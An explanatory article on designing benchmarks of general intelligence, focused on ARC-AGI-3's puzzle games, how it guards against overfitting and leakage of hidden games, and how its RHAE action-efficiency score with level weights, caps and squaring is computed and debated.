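# Designing benchmarks for general intelligence in AI systems: tools, efficiency penalties and fair scoring

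## What a test of general intelligence tries to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with one another and with people. Most benchmarks cover one kind of work, such as writing code or labelling photographs. A benchmark of general intelligence tries to measure how well a system copes with tasks that nobody prepared it for. This is harder to do, because any test consists of particular tasks, and people who want a high score can prepare for those. The designers must also decide what software the system may use, how to treat wasteful solutions and which humans to compare it with. These decisions can change the scores a great deal.

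ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a good example of this. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched it in March 2026 and documented its rules and the reasons for them. The best AI systems scored below 1% at launch. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the Foundation published in September 2026, reports best scores for that model of 62.7% with one way of managing its memory and 99.9% with another.

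### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The ideas behind the test come from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written while Chollet worked at Google. Chollet contrasts two old ideas of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky, in 1968, wanted machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them. John McCarthy, as a later author paraphrased him, wanted machines that handle tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for.

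A program can play chess well without the broader abilities that people use to learn the game. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a machine good at chess would need planning, learning and the rest of human thought, because human players need them. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and its builders had learned little beyond how to build a chess machine. In people, skill at chess is still evidence of intelligence, because no one is born knowing how to play. A strong human player must have learned chess using some broader ability, which would have been useful for other things too.

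Chollet describes two such routes, which he calls "buying" skill. One is to build knowledge into the system. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. But a developer who works out the abstract form of a puzzle and then codes the solution has already done the part that requires intelligence.

The other route is training data. OpenAI trained Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years' worth of play, and Five beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level had found reliable ways to win. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the closest stored one. With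 unlimited data the table could master any video game, but its ability to deal with something really new would stay as weak as it was at the start.

So Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gets out of a given amount of prior knowledge and practice, over some range of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

> skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

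and the system's intelligence is the average over the whole range, with more weight on tasks people care about. "Priors" means what the system knows before it starts, and "experience" means what it takes in while practising.

The full definition puts priors, experience and generalization difficulty on one scale using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. All three are measured relative to the shortest program that performs a task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system gains at each step of practice, added up and divided by the program's length. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the program that is still missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that performed perfectly in practice. If that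 practice program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the measure of intelligence, however high the system scores on it.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, both starting with priors of 0.1. The first needed experience of 0.3 and the second 0.7. The measure divides difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.4 for the first system and 0.8 for the second. With difficulty held equal, the first system counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

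Nobody can compute this sum for a real system, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for building tests and doesn't claim it is the "one true" definition. The definition is deliberately human-centred. Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way as physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but is still helpless on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. On this view, a test of "general" intelligence should cover the range of things people can learn and should measure machines against people. Chollet rejects Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier proposal for a single absolute scale for all possible agents.

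Researchers usually say that a system generalizes if it handles cases missing from its training data. In the 2019 paper, Chollet calls this system-centric generalization and considers it too lenient, because the developer may have seen such cases and built in the answer. *Developer-aware generalization* counts the developer as part of the system taking the test, so the situation must be new to both the system and the people who made it. A fully public test cannot establish this, which is why the ARC benchmarks keep some tasks hidden.

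The definition has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet can mostly accept this objection. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), raises a harder one, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring only aptitude at those puzzles. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that his test predicts performance on anything else.

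Another difficulty has grown since 2019. Chollet recommended that systems with more built-in knowledge than humans have at birth should not take such a test, and language models trained on enormous amounts of text have more. The formula partly addresses this by penalizing a system only for knowledge relevant to the task. Having read every cookbook, for example, doesn't help a model solve a puzzle unrelated to cooking, so it isn't penalized for that knowledge. But this works only to the extent that the tasks are unlike anything in the training data.

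### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet published the first version, a set of static puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain that each puzzle shows typically three pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. In one puzzle, the test-taker fills in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern; in another, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and every puzzle follows a different logic. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

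ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. Chollet had seen the need for something like this in 2019, when he listed among ARC's weaknesses that answers were scored only as right or wrong and that the test-taker had little chance to try out a hypothesis. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. Systems with similar accuracy can differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, found differences of more than a thousandfold, though it compared costs rather than amounts of practice.

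Researchers had already tested learning programs on Atari games for years. ARC Prize argues that those programs could not generalise beyond memorised pixels and that their developers' intelligence was built into them. It also says the tests had no truly hidden set of games and did not account for efficiency.

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard. The first two versions mainly tested whether a system could infer a rule from evidence it was given. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games also require the player to find the evidence, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

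### One turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game

The Foundation calls each game an *environment*. In ls20, one of the earliest, the player moves around a map and brings a symbol to another object, after applying "various transformations" to make it match (*ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025). New players are told none of this. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes environments with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The name is an arbitrary four-character code because a descriptive title might hint at how the game works.

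A turn begins with a *frame*, a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A person sees the frame as a picture, while a model receives it as data. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that each colour is a number from 0 to 15 and that positions count from the top left corner. If the last move made something slide across the screen, several frames arrive in sequence. The model also gets a list of the controls that work in the game and a very short prompt. The prompt in the *ARC-AGI-3* report opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and asks for the exact action to take next.

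There are few controls to choose from. Each game offers some subset of these:

- four keys that usually correspond to up, down, left and right
- a fifth key whose effect varies, for instance rotating or picking something up
- undo
- a click on any one cell

The model replies with the name of one control or, for a click, two coordinates from 0 to 63. When clicking is available, ARC Prize does not reveal which of the 4,096 cells will respond. Human players have the same inputs on a keyboard and mouse.

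The game then updates, sends back the next frame and stays still until the next move, so fast reflexes don't help. The move counts as one *action*, which in ARC-AGI-3 means an input that affects the state of the game. Thinking about the move or running a calculation with an outside tool does not count.

Suppose the model presses "up" and a small block moves a few cells. The block is probably the object it controls. If the model presses "up" again and the block stops at a line of another colour, that suggests the line is a wall. A careful player learns a lot from each such move, and the official score rewards this by comparing the number of actions taken on each level with the number a human player needed.

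A *level* is one stage of a game, and it ends when the player meets the winning condition. Every game has at least six levels. The first is a wordless tutorial, easy enough that a program pressing keys at random will sometimes complete it. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who won the first by luck, without noticing why, reaches the third or fourth without the knowledge it requires.

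The games may assume only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for the basic assumptions about the world that people seem to have from birth or soon after. These assumptions are that objects hold together, continue to exist when hidden, and fall and bounce; that shapes have insides and outsides and can be symmetrical; and that some things move with a purpose. The designers exclude letters, numerals, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go", to keep either a person or a machine from bringing acquired knowledge that the other might lack. Psychologists have not settled how closely the list matches what humans are born with, and Chollet counted that uncertainty among the weaknesses of the first ARC.

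A model's *context window* is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens. If each cell of the grid takes one token, a hundred single-frame turns take more than 400,000 tokens, not counting the model's own thinking. A long game can exceed the context window, and some of the text then has to be dropped.

Part of that decision depends on the *harness*, the software around the model. The harness passes the model each frame, keeps its history, offers it any permitted tools and carries out the actions it chooses. These functions can affect a model's score. In July 2026, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which shows its model GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of one game in OpenAI's own harness. On the official leaderboard at the time, no leading model had got past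 that game's first level.

### The choices a benchmark maker faces

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, and a benchmark maker can measure neither directly. Practical rules have to stand in for both.

A benchmark controls for priors mainly through its choice of *tasks*, since a system can't bring ready-made answers to a problem that is new to it and to its developers. The *scoring rule* must define what counts as experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which is simpler than Chollet's measure but harsher, because an action that yields no new information still counts against the player. A *human comparison* gives the scores a scale, which depends on whether the reference human is the best player, the median one or someone in between.

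*Tools* raise the question of how much of a result to credit to the system and how much to its developer. A model that writes its own map-reading program in the middle of a game has done something different from a model whose developer supplied one, even if both finish the level in the same number of moves. The final issue is the *budget*. Chollet leaves computing time, energy and money out of his definition, while noting that others might reasonably include them. Someone running a test can't ignore them, because each run has to stop after some number of moves or dollars.

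## Keeping the tasks new to the system being tested

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends only on the moves a player makes inside a game, not on earlier practice. This is reasonable for a player who has never seen such a game, since all the learning has to happen during play. But suppose a model has already played thousands of games in which a block slides until it hits a wall and one shape has to match another. It will recognise the next game of that sort within a few moves, finish it quickly, and get the same score as a fast learner. Chollet's formula would count the earlier practice as experience and lower the result. The ARC-AGI-3 score has no such penalty, so the designers have to try to make practice useless.

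### Preparing for the games and preparing for the genre

Overfitting means scoring well by preparing for a particular test, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The Foundation's technical report describes two forms. One, *task-specific overfitting*, is preparing for certain games and then being tested on them. To prove that this is trivial with public games, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every one by replaying recorded human moves. It therefore never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. Hidden games are a good defence against this form of overfitting as long as they stay hidden.

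*Domain-specific overfitting* is preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, and keeping the test tasks secret isn't enough to stop it. A developer can build advice about such games into the harness or train the model on imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a training loop in which a model generates new tasks in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them, an automatic check picks out the correct solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. Since no person has to write the tasks, the loop can produce millions. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, each will be very similar to some of the generated tasks, and the model can rely on memory even though no hidden task has leaked.

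The loop needs tasks with a reliable check, such as the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Games also have one, because the software records when a player completes a level. But games are probably harder to imitate well. The Foundation's own game designers often found coming up with ideas harder than programming them.

Some developers openly prepare their systems for the type of puzzle a benchmark uses. The team NVARC won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and according to Chollet and colleagues, its entry made heavy use of synthetic training data. The rules allowed this. The dispute is mostly about commercial models, whose makers don't publish what they train on.

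### The evidence from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues said that models were overfitting to both older versions of ARC, "accidentally or intentionally", but that they could not tell which. Their evidence was reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think produced during an official test. Models receive the puzzles, like the games, as grids of numbers, and only people see them in colour. The Foundation's prompt did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those digits.

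This passage is very strong evidence that the model had met ARC material in training. The colour code is arbitrary and uncommon elsewhere. In the standard numbering for computer terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The passage is much weaker evidence that Google ran anything like the training loop. The first puzzles have been public since 2019 and researchers have written about them ever since, so a model trained on a large part of the internet could pick up the code without anyone generating practice puzzles. The passage also doesn't show how much the exposure helped. Chollet and colleagues thought it did help but could not say by how much.

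Later scores don't settle the question either. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models that do well on the old puzzles and very badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5%, 92.5% and 7.78% on the same benchmarks. Such gaps could arise because developers prepared for the old format, because the games demand more, or because the harness suits the models badly. OpenAI later nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing how the harness handled the model's memory, without any new training.

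### How ARC-AGI-3 tries to stay new

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, and developers were free to train on them. ARC-AGI-3 has far more hidden games than public ones:

| Set | Games | Who has access | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Demonstration |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and AI providers' servers during a test | Official scores |
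| Private | 55 | A very small number of partners | The prize competition |

The Foundation also built the hidden games to differ from the public ones. They use a wider range of mechanics, with limited overlap, so a developer who generates many imitations of the public games may be training a system on the wrong things. ARC Prize's account of the 2026 competition's first milestone prizes mentions a winner who found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, which suggests that the difference is real.

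The games should also differ from one another, and the Foundation has a practical test for this based on program length. Suppose one 200-line program solves one game and another 200-line program solves a second. If a single program at least 50% shorter than the combined 400 lines, so 200 lines or fewer, can solve both games, the two are probably too similar.

This test applies the notion of program length from Chollet's definition, but its threshold is lenient. If one program of 250 lines solved both games, the pair would pass, even though the second game added only 50 lines to the first. The test can also compare only games that the Foundation has. The designers try to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but they cannot compare their work with an AI company's private training data.

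Testing a commercial model adds another risk because the Foundation must send the hidden games to the provider's servers. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps none of the test data. The Foundation concedes that some leakage is still possible over time, so it calls this set "semi-private". It keeps web search off during tests because a search could expose hidden tasks on the web. It also tells providers not to use its evaluations as a development tool, because even if no game leaks, a company that could test version after version would learn which changes raise the score.

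The Foundation also restricts whose models qualify. A commercial service must bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works well on all sorts of tasks, not just puzzles. This probably keeps out small firms that build models mainly to get a high score. The theory is less convincing for the largest companies, which like to advertise their scores and could add puzzle games to a varied training mix without making their models worse at anything else. The Foundation also tests open models from sources it trusts, at its own discretion, and sends everyone else to a community leaderboard that it does not verify by default.

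If the ARC Prize Foundation finds that a company has targeted the hidden sets, it can remove the results, say so publicly and bar the company permanently. Some of the companies it polices also fund it, including five AI labs it announced as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. It says donations don't affect testing, and an outside academic panel reviews its methods, though not each result.

The Foundation compares scores on public and hidden tasks to detect overfitting. In December 2024, for example, it tested OpenAI's o3 on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 100 semi-private ones "used to assess overfitting" (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Developers can prepare more easily for public tasks, so scores on those tasks should be more inflated. If the gap narrows over the years, the hidden tasks may have been exposed too.

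The last defence is to replace the benchmark roughly once a year, but AI progress has been faster than that. GPT-6 reached almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the benchmark's launch. At that level the gap is no longer useful as a warning sign, because two scores close to 100% can't differ by much.

### Whether the public or the hidden games are harder

To interpret the gap, we need to know which set is harder to begin with, and the Foundation has given contradictory answers. In the April 2026 report, it calls the hidden games "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" and the public ones "materially easier". In the testing policy, it says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. This statement is part of a rule for verifying open-source entries, under which the Foundation accepts an ARC-AGI-3 result only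 if the public and semi-private scores are within 15 percentage points of each other. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 3 for ARC-AGI-2.

One pair of scores supports the April version. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set. OpenAI reported the same figures, rounded, and got the public score with the official harness. But this is only one model, and the difference is equivalent to less than one and a half games in a set of 25.

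The human results don't settle the matter, because the Foundation has released them only for the public games. They do show that people often fail to finish even these "easier" games. The figures in the table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. A game needs at least two solvers to enter any of the three sets, so bp35 and sp80 only just qualified. Stanford's AIMS Lab notes in a dataset entry, also titled *ARC-AGI-3*, that ARC Prize reports only aggregate scores for the hidden games, so outsiders can't make the same check on them.

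Both statements could be true, but of different players. A weak model might score points on the easier public games, while a strong one might finish nearly every game and lose points only on a few awkward ones, such as bp35. The policy may also contain a mistake. The Foundation gives no figures with it, so for now the April version has better support, though that support is thin and comes only from the stated design and one pair of scores.

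If the public games really are harder, a model that has seen neither set before should score higher on the semi-private set. A leak of semi-private games would then widen the gap between the two scores, whereas the policy treats a narrowing gap as the warning sign.

It also makes scores from different sets impossible to compare. In July 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covered OpenAI's experiment with the memory settings, in which Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.16% on the semi-private games. If Sol's score fell by the same proportion on the semi-private games as it did with the official harness, it would be about 22%, and Opus 5 would be ahead. If the public games are harder, Sol's lead would be larger than it looks. The 99% in the title of Zeng and colleagues' article is also a public-set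 score.

### Is practising on puzzle games cheating?

Some people think any such practice defeats the purpose. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that developers always beat these benchmarks by collecting large numbers of similar games, whereas intelligence means facing completely new situations. The Foundation takes nearly the same view for its official leaderboard. It wants to test systems under the same conditions as a person who walks into its testing centre knowing nothing about ARC-AGI-3.

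An earlier post, *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, accused OpenAI's o3 of cheating. People at OpenAI denied fine-tuning the model for ARC. The post takes this to mean only that there was no separate version of o3 for the test, so OpenAI could still have trained the ordinary version on the public puzzles. Even if OpenAI did, "cheated" seems too harsh, because Chollet and colleagues describe the public training puzzles as a way for test-takers to learn the format and the core knowledge that the test assumes. ARC-AGI-3 no longer offers its public games for that purpose.

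But people don't arrive unprepared either, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games before. Puzzles about shapes and movement are also useful training material in general, and there is no clear line between imitations of ARC and other visual puzzles. If training on thousands of varied games makes a model better at exploring unfamiliar software, the model has learned something useful. Designing games that teach such transferable skills is itself difficult.

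Chollet's rule for harnesses might also work for training. The Decoder reported that, in response to OpenAI's July results, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format, and accepted general settings available to every customer. Applied to training, this rule would allow games in general but forbid imitations of ARC-AGI-3. However, outsiders couldn't check whether a company had followed it, because they can't inspect training data the way they can read a published harness. When GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was disappointing how little was known about how the system works, and that the key question was how robust its abilities are.

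The prize competition gives some idea of what specialised preparation can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card. Nobody trained it on the test games. It works out the rules of each game by experiment and keeps notes in files. But the whole system was made for ARC, and one submission used weights from additional reinforcement learning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 72.56%. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in the Foundation's official test without any such help. The models, harnesses and rules all differ, so preparation can explain only part of the gap.

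Chollet's definition allows practice but counts it against the system. To apply this to a commercial model, evaluators would have to know how many similar games it had played in training, and only the company that made it could tell them.

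## Scoring by the number of actions

The ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number a person takes. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists several things an intelligent system should limit, including data, time, computing power and exposure to risk, and makes the "opinionated decision" to fold them all into this one count. The count reflects data and risk better than time and computing power. A player who makes few moves has seen few states of the game and taken few risks, but may have thought for hours at great expense, which the score ignores.

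### From one level to the total score

Moves made to explore a game count just as much as moves made to win it. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), and a player cannot go back to a finished level. Clicks on dead cells probably count too, though this is unclear. The rules count inputs that affect the state of the game, which such clicks don't seem to do, but in 2025 ARC Prize described nearly 350 of an early agent's moves as clicks with no result.

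For each finished level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* divides the human baseline by the AI's action count and squares the result:

> level score = (human baseline ÷ AI actions)²

Each level's baseline is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished it. If the baseline is 10, a system that also takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A system that takes fewer actions than the baseline can score up to 115% on that level.

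The game score is an average of the level scores weighted by level number, so level 4 counts four times as much as level 1. The score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. A player who completes the first four of five levels has completed 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 of the 15 units of weight, so it can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it takes.

The total score is the plain average over all games, so a game with ten levels counts no more than a game with six. In the competition mode of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit*, the average includes games the system never played, so skipping hard games doesn't raise the score.

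Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. An agent finishes the first four in 10, 25, 60 and 80 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level (also its weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Baseline ÷ actions | Squared | Squared × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
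| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03. Dividing that by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 26.9%. If the Foundation used the plain ratio instead of its square, the agent would get 6.1/15, or 40.7%. If it gave credit only for finishing levels, the agent would get 66.7%. So the agent loses 33 percentage points for the level it failed, 26 for its extra moves, and another 14 because the formula squares the ratio.

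The report's formula assumes five levels, but real games have at least six, and the public ones have up to ten. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 4.8% of the score and the last is worth 28.6%. In a ten-level game, they are worth 1.8% and 18.2%.

### Why levels count separately and unequally

The Foundation decided against comparing the total number of actions in a game, though that would be simpler, because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five. Wasting 10% of the moves on level 6 would use five actions, more than all of level 1. With a single total, the long levels would determine nearly all of the score. A player could also make up for wasted moves on one level by saving moves on another, and nobody could tell from the score where a system was weak.

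*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model writes its understanding of a game as a program and tests plans on that program before making a move. With Claude Fable 5, the harness finished each of the 25 public games in fewer total actions than the human, but it got the maximum score in only 19 of them. In the other six, it must have used enough actions on at least one level to lose credit, despite its lower total for the game.

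The weights have a different purpose, which is to make the tutorial level, which random play can pass, count for little and the last level, which usually draws on all the earlier ones, count for most. The drawback is that one late failure lowers the score a lot. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents another harness for these games, lists a rival system's score of 47.6% on the six-level game m0r0. This is 10/21, the maximum for completing four of the six levels. If that system did stop there, it got full credit for the four levels it finished but lost more than half the total score by not finishing the last two.

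### The cap and its change in April 2026

Without a cap, one unusual result could outweigh all the others. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and an AI finds a bug that lets it finish in two, the squared ratio is 100, which gives a level score of 10,000%. The Foundation therefore capped each level's score at 100% at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted at the time that this meant an AI got no bonus for being faster than the human.

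This cap was stricter than its designers intended. ARC Prize noticed that players could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%, because their fast levels couldn't make up for the slow one. On 14 April 2026 it raised the cap to 115%. On the same day it changed the baseline from the second-best human to the median one, mainly to make it less dependent on luck.

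Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels of the five-level game in very few actions, then takes 59 actions on the fifth, where the baseline is 50. It scores 72% on that level. Its score for the whole game would be 90.6% under the old cap, but under the new, higher cap, extra credit from the first four levels raises it to 100%.

But with extra credit alone, an agent that finished only those four levels, at 115% each, would get 76.7%, as though it had finished part of the fifth. The Foundation therefore introduced the ceiling for completed levels in the same software update, according to ARC Prize's release notes. Fast play can now make up for slow play, but not for unfinished levels.

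ARC Prize still describes a score of 100% as beating every level at or above the baseline efficiency. That was true under the old cap but isn't quite true now, because the agent that took 59 actions on the last level used 18% more than the baseline and lost no points.

The equation in the technical report probably contains a mistake. It caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.15² = 1.3225, or 132%, but the report's text and the online documentation both say that the level score stops at 115%. Descriptions of the software agree with the text. The release notes describe a cap on the "per-level score". *Workspace Optimization* (2026), which presents another harness for the games, describes the official scorer as squaring the ratio before capping it. *VISTA* (2026), whose results come from the official scorer, gives the formula in the same order.

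The misprint matters to anyone who reimplements the score from the report. Under the correct rule, an agent that did as well as possible on the first four levels could take up to 59 actions on the fifth and keep its 100%, compared with 83 under the misprinted rule.

Scores from before and after 14 April are also hard to compare because ARC Prize republished 15 of the public games that day (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). *Workspace Optimization* found that the total baseline for these games had risen from 9,215 actions to 10,253. The total for sk48 alone rose from 696 to 1,070. *Workspace Optimization* takes such increases as a sign that the games got harder, but basing the baselines on the median player instead of the second-best would raise them even if the games had not changed. A higher baseline raises the score for a given number of actions. If every baseline in sk48 rose in proportion,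 the same play would score 2.4 times as much on each level, up to the cap. ARC Prize estimates that its scoring changes shifted overall scores by only half a percentage point, for both people and AI.

### Where the formula came from

The technical report names a measure from robotics as its model. In 2018, research on robots that find their way through buildings had become hard to compare, because every group used its own tests. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a common score called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL). For each trip, the score is

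> success × shortest path ÷ path taken

where success is 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it didn't. The final figure is the average over all trips. A robot that succeeds half the time by the best route gets 0.5. A robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary also gets 0.5.

RHAE has the same structure, but it scores levels instead of trips and uses a human player instead of the shortest path as the baseline. It needs a cap because an AI can easily use fewer moves than a person who is seeing a game for the first time, whereas no trip can be shorter than the shortest path. Anderson and colleagues had already suggested measuring human scores to find out what a good result would be.

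They also wanted the robot to announce that it had arrived, so that it couldn't get credit for reaching the goal by chance. ARC-AGI-3 has no such rule, so a player can finish a level without knowing why.

The robotics paper *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) criticized SPL because the shortest path isn't always the fastest and because SPL doesn't penalize a robot for pausing or turning on the spot. RHAE avoids part of this problem because it counts every input to the game equally, including turns, but it still doesn't penalize pausing to think.

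*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) pointed out another fault in SPL, which is much stricter on short trips than on long ones. RHAE has the same fault, and squaring makes it worse. One wasted move lowers the score to 69% on a level with a baseline of five, but only to 96% on a level with a baseline of 50. The weights help a little if the short levels come early, as in vc33.

RHAE also draws on a type of graph that ARC Prize used for the 2025 preview of the games. ARC Prize took it from *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, a paper from the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. The graph plots the level reached against the number of actions so far, so the width of each step is the number of actions spent on that level. A player who catches on quickly produces short steps, while one who is stuck or tries everything at random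 produces a long flat line. RHAE compares the width of each step with the human one.

### Squared or linear

SPL uses the plain ratio, and the ARC-AGI-3 software did the same until 9 March 2026, when ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights. The Foundation's reason is that a plain ratio penalizes wasted actions too lightly, since a system that needs twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit.

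| Actions compared with the baseline | Plain ratio | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 91% | 83% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |

The 2025 preview competition gives some support to this view. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It learned which clicks changed the picture and otherwise searched more or less at random, using 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. The designers wanted to test understanding, but a brute-force approach won under the old rules.

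But the plain ratio already penalized brute force quite heavily. Another search program, Explore It Till You Solve It, completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. Fluxonian, an entry that used a language model, completed only five levels but took just 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%.

In *momom2's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter momom2 states the best-known objections most bluntly. The commenter argues that the formula punishes play below human level quadratically "for no reason", and that in practice the score is "close to a binary metric" of whether the AI matches good human play.

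The first complaint is wrong as stated, because the Foundation did give a reason for squaring the ratio. A better complaint is that the argument about half credit justifies some penalty steeper than the plain ratio, but not specifically an exponent of 2 rather than 1.5 or 3. Anderson and colleagues thought even their unsquared measure was "rather stringent" and expected 0.5 to be a good score in an unfamiliar building, but they compared against the best possible route, which is a harder standard than an ordinary first-time player.

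The harshness of the squaring depends a lot on that standard. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applied the squared formula to a set of mazes and set the standard at 70% of each maze's move limit. An agent that reached the exit on its last permitted move would still score 49%.

The claim that the score is nearly binary looks exaggerated. *OPINE-World* reports a score for each public game with GPT-5.5 in its harness. The system scored 100% on 13 games and between 37% and 99% on the other 12. It completed every level in 21 games, so in eight of those it lost points only for extra moves.

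momom2 is on firmer ground in saying that the score tells us most about systems close to human level. Squaring pushes weak systems together near zero. At launch, the Foundation's table had four leading models between 0.1% and 0.5%, and it would be hard to say anything useful about the differences between them.

Squaring can also change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels of a game but always takes twice as many actions as the human baseline. Another matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. The plain ratio gives the first agent 50% and the second 40%. Squaring lowers the first agent's score to 25% and leaves the second's at 40%. There's a case for the squared ranking if the goal is to measure who learns most from each move, but most people who wanted a job done would surely pick the agent that finished.

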